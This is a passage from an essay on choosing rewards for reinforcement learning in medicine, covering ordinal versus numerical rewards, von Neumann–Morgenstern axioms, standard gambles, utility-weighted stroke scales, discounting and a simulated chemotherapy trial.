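Alternatively, there may be no true exchange rate until somebody chooses one. Stevens's remark that averages of ordinal data are "in error" would then have no clear application, because it assumes that the steps between grades have real sizes. A reward of −1 would be arbitrary, since other numbers would have just as much support, but it need not be wrong, just as a country isn't wrong to drive on the left because it could as easily have chosen the right.

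An arbitrary choice can still be a bad way to make a decision. An arbitrary traffic rule can work because drivers mostly need everyone to follow the same one, but policy B kills 40 patients in 100. If the designer chose the reward of −1 only because it was customary, they can't give those patients a reason for the risk. This seems to me the sound part of the complaint about numerical rewards, whether or not they are biased.

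"Bias" can also mean, more loosely, favouring one side of an open question. Rewards of 1/0/−1 do favour treatment, but any rule that chooses between B and no treatment must favour one or the other. Joppen and Fürnkranz's simpler ordinal algorithm would choose B, because patients do better with it in 60 cases out of 100 and worse in 40. That choice passes the test of meaningfulness, since it stays the same however anyone spaces the rewards, but the order of the outcomes still gives no reason to prefer B to no treatment.

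### Errors in averaging ratings

Research on questionnaires, where it is clearer what counts as an error, has found errors from treating ordinal ratings as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, reports that Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and that all 68 used metric models. These are methods, such as the t test, that assume the distances between numbers are meaningful. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) summarise Liddell and Kruschke's findings that metric models can detect differences that don't exist, miss differences that do, misjudge their size and even reverse their direction.

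Liddell and Kruschke instead prefer the ordered-probit model. It assumes that each rating reflects an underlying continuous quantity, such as how much a viewer liked a film, and that this quantity follows a bell curve. Cut-points divide the curve into the available ratings. So if the model describes this quantity correctly, the errors are departures from the truth about it.

*Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, gives an example from Kruschke's work with Liddell. A t test on the star ratings of two films strongly favoured one, while an ordered-probit model strongly favoured the other and fitted the ratings much better. A reader commented that he would have bought the film that the ordered-probit model ranked lower. Kruschke replied that the underlying mean is not the only guide to a film's quality, and that the results are hard to interpret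 because reviewers choose which films to rate. The reader was still puzzled that the model gave the film he preferred the lower mean, because it seemed to differ from the other mainly in having fewer one-star ratings and more four-star ones.

An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. The cut-points here are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average rating | Ordered-probit mean |
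|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First film | 20% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 60% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Second film | 5% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 60% | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Most viewers gave each film five stars, so the centre of each bell curve lies above the top cut-point. The first film has more one-star ratings, so its curve must be wider, and a wider curve needs a higher centre to keep 60% of its area above the cut-point.

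Yet at every star level, the second film has at least as large a share of ratings at or above that level as the first, so any numbers that increase with the stars would give it the higher average. The ordered-probit model gives the opposite result because it derives the distances between levels from an assumed bell curve. It may describe how people rate films better than a t test does, but like the t test, it adds information to the order.

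A better model of ratings would not settle the treatment problem either, because even a perfect scale of patients' health would not determine how many cures justify a death.

### The evidence from emotion ratings

Joppen and Fürnkranz cite a review of ways to label emotions for their claim that numbers assigned to an order cannot be unbiased. In that review, *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2017) favour asking people to compare examples over having them score an emotion's intensity directly, partly because people judge each new example against what they have recently seen. The same score may therefore mean different things at the start and end of a session.

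Several of the studies they review support this:

- People labelling emotions in videos agreed with one another significantly more when they marked only changes in emotion than when they marked its level.
- Players of two games gave more consistent answers when they ranked their experiences than when they rated them, and the order of the questions affected ratings more than rankings.
- In work on emotional speech, a program that learned from ranked pairs beat two methods that did not by over 10% when tested on new data.

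The speech result is weaker evidence against numbers than it first appears. The program learned from ranked pairs, but the researchers derived those pairs from numerical scores and included only pairs whose scores were at least a set distance apart.

The review argues reasonably that comparisons are often a more reliable way to collect opinions about emotions. Most of the biases it discusses are in how people report what they perceive, and researchers can detect them by checking ratings against those of other raters or against repeated answers. The review does not study rewards or prove that unbiased numbers are impossible. Yannakakis and colleagues say that the evidence does not force anyone to accept their view of emotions, and that a model trained on rankings can produce numerical intensities.

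Their findings would be a good reason to distrust rewards obtained by asking doctors to score outcomes from one to ten, but they do not support Joppen and Fürnkranz's more general claim that any numbers assigned to an order add bias.

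## The reply from expected utility theory: some trade-off is unavoidable

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out an exchange rate between outcomes, such as cures and deaths, from a person's choices between gambles. Their theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid trade-offs altogether, because it implies that a person whose preferences meet four conditions already trades the worst outcome against the best at a definite rate, even if they have never put a number on either.

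### Four conditions on preferences

The conditions, or axioms, concern preferences between lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one result. A ≽ B means that a person considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that they consider A better, and A ~ B means that they consider the two equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The table adapts Stefánsson's account in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

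| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two lotteries | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides never changes a preference | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 |

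The theorem also assumes that only the final probabilities matter, so winning two coin tosses in a row counts the same as drawing the only winning ticket out of four.

A person meets these conditions if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only positive affine transformations of the utilities preserve this property, so the utilities form an interval scale.

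The proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the break-even probability, the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The person prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

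The treatment heals 70 patients in 100, leaves 10 as they were and kills 20. Suppose one patient considers staying ill as good as a 90% chance of health and a 10% chance of death. If health is worth 1 and death 0, staying ill is worth 0.9 to this patient and the treatment is worth 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.79, so they should decline it. A patient who considers staying ill only as good as a 75% chance of health and a 25% chance of death should accept, because the treatment is then worth 0.775 and staying ill 0.75.

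*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) restates the theorem for reinforcement learning. Expected total reward can express a goal exactly when the underlying preferences over lotteries on complete courses of events meet the four conditions. In this version, the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action require further assumptions about sequences.

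The theorem answers part of Joppen and Fürnkranz's complaint by showing that numerical rewards can represent preferences exactly. Rewards of 1 for health, 0 for staying ill and −9 for death do so for the first patient. Numbers chosen only to respect the order of the outcomes also imply preferences between gambles, but possibly ones that nobody holds.

A designer who knows only the order of the outcomes has no preference between many pairs of lotteries, and so does not satisfy completeness. Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because some lotteries are too far from real life for anyone to have an honest opinion about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness. Most decision theorists require only that a person's preferences could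 be completed without violating the other axioms. But a program still has to either treat the patient or not, and methods for choosing with partly known utilities have to handle that forced choice.

### Asking for the break-even probability

The *standard gamble* applies the theorem directly. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns people with brain tumours in the UK, describes the usual procedure. An interviewer asks someone to choose between living in a given state of health for a fixed time and taking a gamble that either restores perfect health or kills them immediately. The interviewer looks for the lowest probability of perfect health at which the person would accept the gamble, and that probability is the utility of the state.

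To answer the question, people must state a trade-off that a reward scheme would otherwise settle for them without their noticing. If someone answers 0.9, a designer can set health to 1, staying ill to 0 and death to −9. An answer of 0.95 gives −19 for death, and 0.99 gives −99. Small errors near the top of the scale therefore greatly change how many cures are needed to offset a death, and people may find it hard to imagine the difference between a 5% risk and a 1% risk.

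Many conditions are too mild or too brief for anyone to risk death over. For these, researchers chain two gambles, as in *Population-based utility scores for HPV infection and cervical squamous cell carcinoma*. The first gamble compares the mild condition with a chance of either full health or a more serious illness, and the second uses the risk of death to find the utility of that illness. In an invented example, if the serious illness has a utility of 0.6 and the person would accept up to a 10% risk of it to avoid the milder condition, the milder condition has a utility of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The calculation relies on independence because it substitutes one gamble for an outcome inside another.

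Other methods do not use gambles. A *time trade-off* asks how many years of full health would be as good as, say, ten years in the state. With a *visual analogue scale*, people mark the state's position on a line from worst to best. The methods do not always agree. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* reports that patients with cancer of the oesophagus gave every health state a lower value on the visual scale than in the standard gamble. A designer who used the visual scores would treat illness as worse than the patients' gambles imply, and so would accept more deaths in return for cures.

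People have long disagreed about whether values measured without reference to risk should guide risky choices. *Expected utility* (2002) recalls that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older idea of utility without risk. Someone might regard eight healthy years as equal to ten years of illness and still refuse a gamble with a 20% chance of death. The theorem supports averaging only numbers that describe preferences between gambles.

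### Weights for outcomes after a stroke

Doctors commonly grade recovery from a stroke on the modified Rankin scale, which has seven ordered levels from no symptoms to death. For years, researchers either compared the share of patients on each side of a cut-off or analysed the whole order without assigning values to the levels. They can now also use the utility-weighted scale, which gives each level a weight. *Improving Visualization Methods of Utility-Weighted Disability Outcomes for Stroke Trials* (Tokunboh, Sung and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard weights. The last column of the table shows what the weights would be if the levels were equally spaced.

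| Level | Condition | Standard weight | Equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Symptoms without significant disability | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Slight disability | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Needs some help but can walk alone | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Cannot walk without help | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Bedridden and fully dependent | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Dead | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tokunboh and colleagues trace the weights to studies of patients and health-care providers in several countries. *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials* describes two ways to produce such weights. Researchers can calculate an average value for patients at each level from their answers to EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on quality of life. The values for these answers usually come from members of the public, often through time trade-offs. Researchers can also use disability weights, which come from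 estimates of how bad each condition is. Some of these estimates rest on *person trade-offs*, in which people are asked how many patients with one condition they would help at the expense of patients with another.

Neither route normally uses the standard gamble, although researchers have used it with stroke survivors, people at risk of a stroke and healthy people. *Health state descriptions to elicit stroke values* found seven studies that elicited stroke values directly, most often through standard gambles or time trade-offs. The person trade-off may suit a trial better than it first seems, because a trial also involves weighing benefits to some patients against harm to others.

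The weights imply exchange rates. At level 4, a full recovery gains 0.67 and a death loses 0.33, so one recovery makes up for two deaths. At level 3, it takes nearly two recoveries to make up for one death. A treatment that saves lives but leaves all survivors at level 5 scores nothing. Some readers will find these rates shocking, but they can inspect and object to the weights, which is harder when a researcher has simply numbered the levels from 0 to 6.

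Supporters such as Tokunboh and colleagues similarly argue that the usual uniform spacing is arbitrary, while the weights reflect how patients and society value each level. With a cut-off, a patient who goes from bedridden to walking with help counts as no better off if both levels fall on the same side. The DAWN trial of clot removal 6 to 24 hours after a stroke used the weighted scale as a main outcome. A recent trial protocol for patients with bleeding in the brain, *International Care Bundle Evaluation in Cerebral Hemorrhage Research (I-CATCHER)*, makes it the primary outcome.

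### Disagreement about the weights

The values assigned to outcomes vary most at the bottom of the scale. In *Dependency and health utilities in stroke*, Ali, MacIsaac and colleagues (2017) applied value sets from 13 countries to the questionnaire answers of 3,858 patients. The value of level 0 ranged only from 0.88 to 0.95, while that of level 5 ranged from −0.48 to 0.22, where a negative value means a state worse than death. The patients were the same throughout, so the differences came from the value sets. Even the order of the outcomes depends on the value set, since some put level 5 above death and others put it below.

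*Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale* (Rebchuk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) combined 24 studies with 22,389 patients. The utility weights differed substantially between questionnaires, and between studies that used the same questionnaire. The EQ-5D weights did not differ significantly between continents, but the comparison included only five European and two Asian studies, so it could easily have missed a difference.

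To see whether this matters in practice, Rebchuk and colleagues reanalysed 18 major stroke trials with nine sets of EQ-5D weights. In 15 trials all nine sets gave the same verdict on whether the treatment had a statistically significant effect. The other three depended on the weights:

- REVASCAT, a trial of clot removal, stayed positive with five sets and lost significance with four.
- THRACE, also on clot removal, stayed positive with only one.
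- INTERACT2, a trial of lowering blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, had fallen just short of significance and became positive with five.

These changes may sound more dramatic than they are, because the original results were close to the threshold for significance, and crossing it does not mean that a treatment went from helpful to harmful. But in two further trials, ECASS III and PROACT2, none of the nine sets of weights reproduced the published positive result, which came from comparing outcomes on either side of a cut-off. In those trials, using weights at all mattered more than which set was used.

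The answers also depend on who gives them. In the studies that reported it, a median of 23% of the questionnaires were completed by relatives or other proxies, who may rate a patient's life more negatively than the patient would. Rebchuk and colleagues also cite a trial in which patients' own values shifted between 3 and 12 months after the stroke, although their Rankin level stayed the same. They recommend that each trial collect its own weights, or report the Rankin level and quality of life as separate outcomes. Reporting them separately avoids an average that few patients would agree with, but readers have to make the trade-off themselves if the two outcomes conflict.

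The weights can also produce a skewed distribution of scores, and *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials* warns that researchers may then apply tests that assume a normal distribution. A suitable test would solve this problem without changing the weights.

Researchers have tried to improve the weights by changing their source. In *Utility-weighted modified rankin scale scores in patients with ischemic stroke*, Irie, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) estimated weights from 1,452 Japanese patients, using Japanese values. In *Weights for ordinal analyses of the modified Rankin Scale in stroke trials*, Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2020) looked at what happened to patients at each level over five years, including deaths, dementia and the cost of care. Such data can show where one step on the scale leads to a much worse future, but someone still has to decide how bad dementia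 is compared with death.

The stroke weights are therefore rough, but not arbitrary in the way that a customary −1 for a loss is. People can dispute who should answer, which question to ask and how to average the replies, and better data would settle some of those disputes. The theorem helps less than it seems to, because it covers only one person's preferences and provides no way to combine those of many people.

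### Must some risk of death be worth taking?

The continuity axiom rules out the simplest way to avoid a trade-off, which is to refuse even the smallest risk of death for a cure. If a person prefers health to illness and illness to death, there must be some chance of a cure, short of certainty, at which they consider a gamble between a cure and death as good as staying ill.

Stefánsson discusses an old example in which the prize is only £10. Many people say that no chance of winning £10 could justify any risk of losing their life. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, despite the tiny risk of being hit by a car. Their behaviour suggests that they accept continuity.

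Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this shows only that taking such risks can be reasonable. For continuity to be a requirement of rationality, refusing them must be unreasonable. Also, people crossing a street may not think about death at all, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of their considered preferences.

A person who always refuses tiny risks may give up a great deal over a lifetime for a very small reduction in total risk. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if refusing would be unreasonable as a general policy. That reply may work for a person deciding whether to cross a road, but it works less well for a program, because the designer is choosing a general policy that may apply to thousands of patients.

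A more ambitious argument, which began with the philosopher Larry Temkin, starts from small steps. Take five states of health: well, mildly ill, moderately ill, severely ill and dead. Suppose a patient would accept a 10% risk of dropping one level for a 90% chance of rising one, and regards that gamble as exactly as good as staying put. This holds for each of the three middle states:

mild ~ 0.9 well + 0.1 moderate

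moderate ~ 0.9 mild + 0.1 severe

severe ~ 0.9 moderate + 0.1 dead

We can now replace "moderate" in the first line with the gamble in the second, and "severe" in the result with the gamble in the third. Being mildly ill is then exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of being well, a 9% chance of staying mildly ill, a 0.9% chance of being moderately ill and a 0.1% chance of death. By accepting the smaller trade-offs, the patient has committed to risking death for a cure of a mild illness, though they never agreed to that directly.

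Temkin's own proof assumed expected utility theory, and so assumed what it set out to prove. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz repaired it, assuming only that "equally good" is transitive and that a prize can be swapped for an equally good one. They suspect that the fault lies in the small steps. Each looks harmless, but together they can make a large difference, as when removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. In the example with five states, the step from severe illness to death is hardly small, so a patient could reasonably reject the third line.

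The rule that equally good prizes can be swapped is open to dispute, but Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the same conclusion without it. He assumes instead that making a bad outcome less likely can always make up for it being slightly worse. He blocks the conclusion by drawing a line below which outcomes count as catastrophic and dropping the assumption for steps that cross it. This is consistent, but somebody has to decide where the line goes, and it treats two almost identical outcomes on either side very differently.

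A program can still have a goal without continuity. Colaço Carr and colleagues adapt an example of unacceptable risk from Jensen's *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (2012) and show that no reward function can express it. They also prove that for tasks of fixed length, a best policy exists under a condition milder than continuity, which their example meets. Giving up continuity usually leads to priority rules, which put avoiding the worst outcome ahead of everything else.

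For most medical decisions, though, continuity is plausible. The £10 example is persuasive because the prize is trivial, but a cure for a serious illness is not. People have operations that carry a small risk of death, usually after a doctor has told them about the risk. Travelling to the hospital also carries a small risk of death, so someone who refused every such risk would have to avoid the journey too.

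### Does the rate stay the same at every level of risk?

Independence keeps the exchange rate between cures and deaths constant. For a patient with a break-even probability of 0.9, nine cures offset one death. A drug that gave this gamble to only one patient in ten and left the rest ill would cure 9% and kill 1%, and by independence it would be exactly as good as no drug. The rate also holds when the risk of death is already high, so lowering that risk from 50% to 49% is worth as many lost cures as lowering it from 1% to zero.

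Many people would pay more for the last step, because it removes the risk entirely. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais used this kind of preference to make the best-known case against independence. Stefánsson gives a version with numbered tickets. In the first choice, you can take £2,400 for certain or draw one of 34 tickets, of which 33 pay £2,500 and one pays nothing. In the second, you draw one of 100 tickets. One option pays £2,400 on 34 of them, and the other pays £2,500 on 33.

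Many people take the certain £2,400 in the first choice and the chance of £2,500 in the second. No set of utilities fits both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 34 × u(£2,400) to be greater than 33 × u(£2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. The second choice is the first with 66 losing tickets added to both options, and under the independence axiom, adding them should not change which option a person prefers.

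Savage made the forbidden choices himself when he first met a problem of this kind. On reflection he decided he had made a mistake, and changed his mind to fit the theory. His reasoning has some force. If your ticket is among the 66 losers, your choice makes no difference; otherwise, you face exactly the first choice.

Others keep independence but describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing when you could have had £2,400 for certain brings disappointment or regret, so it is a worse outcome than getting nothing in the second choice. Once this fourth outcome is added to the three sums of money, the preferences no longer conflict. This is sensible if the disappointment is real and matters. But if one may add a new outcome whenever a choice breaks the axiom, the axiom no longer rules anything out. A designer would also need more rewards, for example separate ones for death after a treatment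 the patient could safely have refused and death when there was no safe option.

Stefánsson and his fellow philosophers Lara Buchak and Richard Bradley defend the Allais choices as rational. They think a person may care about risk itself as well as the outcomes. Two people might value every sum of money the same way, yet one accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100 and the other declines because they dislike gambling. Expected utility theory has to describe this as a difference in how they value money. According to Stefánsson, most economists still accept the theory as a standard for rational choice, even if they use other theories to predict what people do.

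The economist Matthew Rabin found a related problem. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount. The theory can explain their caution only by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, and over large sums the effect becomes absurd. Utilities that fit people's answers about small gambles may therefore be a poor guide to large ones.

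The same ambiguity affects the standard gamble. A patient who demands a 95% chance of a cure before accepting the gamble may find their illness bearable, or may find it dreadful and hate taking risks. The difference hardly matters to a program deciding whether to offer that patient the same gamble, because the answer already reflects both how bad the illness seems to the patient and how they feel about risk. But it does matter if the designer applies the number to gambles with a different level of risk, or uses it to judge how badly off the patient is.

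The trade-off between cures and deaths remains even without independence. As long as continuity holds, a patient with Allais's preferences still has a break-even probability for each choice, but the trade-off rate depends on how much risk is already present. A designer would therefore have to ask about small and large risks separately instead of relying on one standard gamble.

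## Adding rewards over time: when many small gains offset one disaster

In the gambles so far, each person had a single outcome. A program that manages a long course of treatment may instead receive a reward every month, and it compares policies by their expected total reward. If every good month earns a point, enough good months will outweigh any finite penalty for a death. The designer therefore has to consider how often and when each reward can occur, as well as its size.

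### Weng's example as a gamble

In Weng's two-state example, the bold action earns a large reward but half the time leads to a step with no reward, while the safe action always earns a smaller reward. The bold action is better if the large, smaller and zero rewards are set to 2, 1 and 0, but the safe action is better if they are set to 10, 9 and 0.

The reversal is easier to understand if we count how often each reward occurs, with each step counting half as much as the one before. The safe policy earns the small reward at every step, which comes to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 small rewards. For the bold policy, write b for the big reward and V for the policy's total value. The program earns b straight away. Half the time it is back where it started at the next step, and otherwise it takes one step longer, so

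V = b + ½ × ½ × V + ½ × ¼ × V = b + 0.375V,

which gives V = 1.6b. The bold policy therefore earns the equivalent of 1.6 big rewards. All its steps together must also count as 2, so the steps with no reward make up the other 0.4.

The program is effectively choosing between a safe action that gives a small reward for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of a big reward and a 20% chance of nothing. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the gamble is better because the small reward is only 50% of the big one. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the small reward is 90% of the big one, so the safe action is better.

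The 80% depends partly on the discount. If the program maximised its long-run average reward instead, the bold policy would earn the big reward on only two-thirds of its steps. With the small reward set at 0.7 of the big one, this change alone would switch the program from the bold policy to the safe one.

### The assumptions behind a weighted count

Weng also worked out what a person must accept for this kind of addition to represent their preferences. He describes a course of events only by how many times each grade of reward occurs in it, with or without discounting. He then proposes three axioms:

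- **A1:** The person can compare any two sets of counts, and their preferences do not run in circles.
- **A2:** Adding one more of the same reward to both sets never changes which is better.
- **A3:** If one set is better than another, repeating that advantage often enough makes up for any other difference.

Weng proves that preferences meet these conditions exactly when one can reproduce the preferences by giving each grade a number, multiplying it by the grade's count, and choosing the set with the higher total. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore behave as if they had numerical rewards, even though the axioms do not mention any.

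The third axiom lets small gains offset a disaster. If a month with slightly less nausea is better than an ordinary month, then some number of these milder months must make up for a death. Weng finds the axioms natural, and he objects to ranking rewards strictly by priority because one best reward would then beat a hundred of the second best. That objection is good when the rewards are prizes, but less persuasive when the priority is to avoid deaths.

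The second axiom is open to doubt too. Someone might prefer a month in hospital to a month of pain at home, but change their mind if they had already spent nine months in hospital. A weighted count can't represent this preference, because it assigns every month in hospital the same value, however many came before.

Weng's own method replaces the numbers with a reference point, a chosen set of counts to compare policies with. It favours the policy whose rewards most often match or beat those in the reference point. But the reference point also fixes the distances between grades. One with one big and one small reward has the same effect as rewards of 2, 1 and 0, while one with one big and nine small rewards is equivalent to 10, 9 and 0. The designer's choice of reference point therefore still determines the trade-off, though describing a typical course of events may be easier than choosing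 numbers.

### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, found in Sutton and Barto's textbook, is the claim that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out the conditions under which it holds. They start from preferences over lotteries on whole histories and assume the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

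Under those axioms alone, the reward for a step can be the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far, so the reward may depend on everything that has already happened. The standard model requires a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*.

The axiom is simplest without discounting. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a patient recovers or dies, and the patient goes through a month of harsh chemotherapy beforehand in only one of those cases. The harsh month comes before recovery in the first lottery and before death in the second. Both lotteries give a 50% chance each of recovery, death and the harsh month, so the axiom requires the patient to be indifferent between them. Many people would prefer the first, because the suffering would at least lead to something. A sum of separate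 rewards for each step can't represent that preference unless the program's description of the present includes the earlier treatment.

With discounting, adding the same month to the start of two possible futures multiplies the difference between their values by the discount γ, which is less than 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that a sum of discounted rewards can represent preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy all five axioms. The preferences also determine the discount, which can vary from one kind of step to another.

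*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown limits to the reward hypothesis. It proves that there are tasks no reward of this kind can express, and provides algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists. In a medical version of one of its examples, a doctor wants to give a patient two drugs, A and B, one each month in either order, but never the same drug twice. If each drug has a fixed reward in each month, the rewards for A-then-B and B-then-A add up to the same total as those for A-then-A and B-then-B, so the two permitted courses can't both score higher than the two forbidden ones. Bowling and colleagues trace this problem to the fifth axiom. Recording the patient's last drug in the state removes it.

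Goals that limit risk cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible while keeping the death rate at or below 5%. One drug cures 50% and kills 5%, and another cures 90% and kills 10%. The hospital must choose the first. But if only a random half of the patients will receive the drug and the rest will stay ill, the second drug cures 45% and kills 5% overall, so the hospital should choose it instead. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can also violate continuity.

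*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the hypothesis with helping to produce many of the field's successes, but stresses that a reward function can encode a goal only if any two outcomes can be compared and all outcomes share a common scale. Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows only that anyone who adds up rewards for nausea and death has to treat them as if they shared a scale, not that they do.

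### Cures, deaths and the number of months

Zhao and colleagues' simulated cancer trial, which assigns a reward of −60 to a death, shows that adding rewards over time can matter a great deal. The program chooses a dose of chemotherapy each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, the harm the drug does to the patient.

*Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (2023) uses the same equations for tumour size and toxicity, and lists all its rewards. They have four thresholds and eight scores, the same numbers that Fürnkranz and colleagues counted in the original, but the reward for death is −6 instead of −60. The scheme therefore seems to be the original divided by ten, which doesn't change any decision. The table multiplies the scores by ten to match the original scale.

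| What happens in the month | Score |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60 |
| The tumour is gone | +15 |
| The tumour shrinks by at least 0.5 but remains | +5 |
| The tumour grows by at least 0.5 | −5 |
| Toxicity falls by at least 0.5 | +5 |
| Toxicity rises by at least 0.5 | −5 |
| Either measure changes by less than 0.5 | 0 |

A patient who survives the month receives one score for the tumour and one for toxicity. The paper gives death a high penalty and a cure a relatively large bonus, on the grounds that survival is the main clinical concern. This is a sensible reason for the order of the outcomes, but it doesn't explain why the penalty for death should be four times the bonus for a cure.

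If we look at a single month, ignore toxicity and score no change as 0, four cures offset one death, so a gamble between a cure and death breaks even when the chance of a cure is 60/75, or 0.8. But the formula awards the 15 points in every month when the tumour is at zero, and in this simulation a cured tumour never returns. Read literally, the formula gives a patient cured in the first month the bonus six times, for a total of 90. The gamble then breaks even at 60/150, or 0.4, in the first month, but still needs a 0.8 chance of a cure in the last. Running the simulation for a year would lower the first-month figure to 0.25.

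An early cure may be worth more than a late one, because the patient spends longer free of cancer. Here, though, the number of months in the simulation determines how much more it earns. To make every cure worth 15, the program would have to award the points only in the month when the tumour disappears.

The smaller bonuses matter less. Until the tumour is gone, a fall of at least 0.5 in tumour size always comes with a rise of at least 0.5 in toxicity, and vice versa, so the two scores cancel. Patients in this simulation therefore can't accumulate twelve small improvements to offset a death, although the table alone suggests they could.

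### Distant deaths

Discounting makes later deaths count for less, so fewer immediate cures are needed to offset them. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a death ten steps away counts 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, as much as a death now. If four immediate cures offset an immediate death, only about 1.4 immediate cures would offset the later one. A program could therefore favour a drug that helps at once and causes fatal heart damage later, even though the program's designer thought four cures were needed for each death.

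The effect of a discount also depends on the length of a step. A discount of 0.9 a month reduces the weight of a death a year away to 0.28, while the same discount applied weekly reduces it to 0.004. A designer who switches from monthly to weekly decisions has to adjust the discount to give later harm the same weight.

Designers sometimes use a discount for mathematical reasons, as Weng does to avoid problems with infinite sums. A medical reason is harder to find. The probabilities should already include the chance that a patient dies of something else first, so the uncertainty of the future does not justify a discount. One might reasonably regard a later death as less bad because the patient has lived longer, but rewarding the time lived expresses that more directly.

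### When adding a constant matters

In a single gamble, adding the same constant to every reward never changes the decision. The same is true of a sequence if every course of treatment has the same number of steps, because every total then changes by the same amount. But if death ends the rewards early, patients who die collect the constant fewer times, so adding it can change which treatment is chosen.

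Suppose one policy keeps a patient alive but no better for six months, and another kills the patient in the first month. With the scores above, and ignoring toxicity, the first policy earns 0 and the second −60. Subtracting 15 from every monthly score preserves the order of the monthly outcomes and the distances between them. But the first policy now earns 6 × (−15) = −90, while the second earns only −75 because scoring stops when the patient dies, so the program selects the second policy.

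Designers often subtract a small amount from the reward at every step to make a program finish its task quickly. This is reasonable for a robot leaving a maze, but risky when dying is also a way to finish. One remedy is to keep counting the months after a death and apply any added constant to them too. In the example, the second policy would then earn −75 − 5 × 15 = −150, and the original difference of 60 points would return.

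This is also why Bowling and colleagues find that a goal determines its rewards only up to a positive multiplier. Adding a constant to all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities also leaves preferences unchanged, but adding one to the reward for every step can change them, because it changes the total more for longer histories.

### Learning a policy without a number for death

Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced Zhao's rewards with comparisons between courses of treatment. Their method also involves a trade-off, although it assigns no numerical reward to death.

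The program trained on 1,000 simulated patients, whose initial tumour size and toxicity were random numbers between 0 and 2. Each month it chose a dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. The risk of death depended on the sum of tumour size and toxicity, and was about 13% a month when both were 1. A higher dose shrank the tumour by as much as it raised toxicity, so it did not directly change the sum unless it removed the tumour. A dose therefore affected survival mostly in later months, which makes this a fair test of planning ahead.

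To compare two doses for a patient in a given condition, the program simulated ten pairs of treatment courses. A course won its pair if the patient survived it but not the other course. If the patient survived both, a course won if it had lower peak toxicity or a smaller final tumour and was no worse on the other measure. Otherwise, neither course won.

The program recorded a preference for one dose over another only if that dose won significantly more pairs. It then used these preferences to learn a rule for choosing doses, and repeated the process up to ten times.

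In tests on new patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than random or constant dosing, and the difference was statistically significant. Each constant dose gave a different compromise between tumour size and toxicity, and randomly assigning patients to different constant doses would give compromises in between. No such mixture could match the learned policy on both measures, though some did better on both than choosing a random dose each month.

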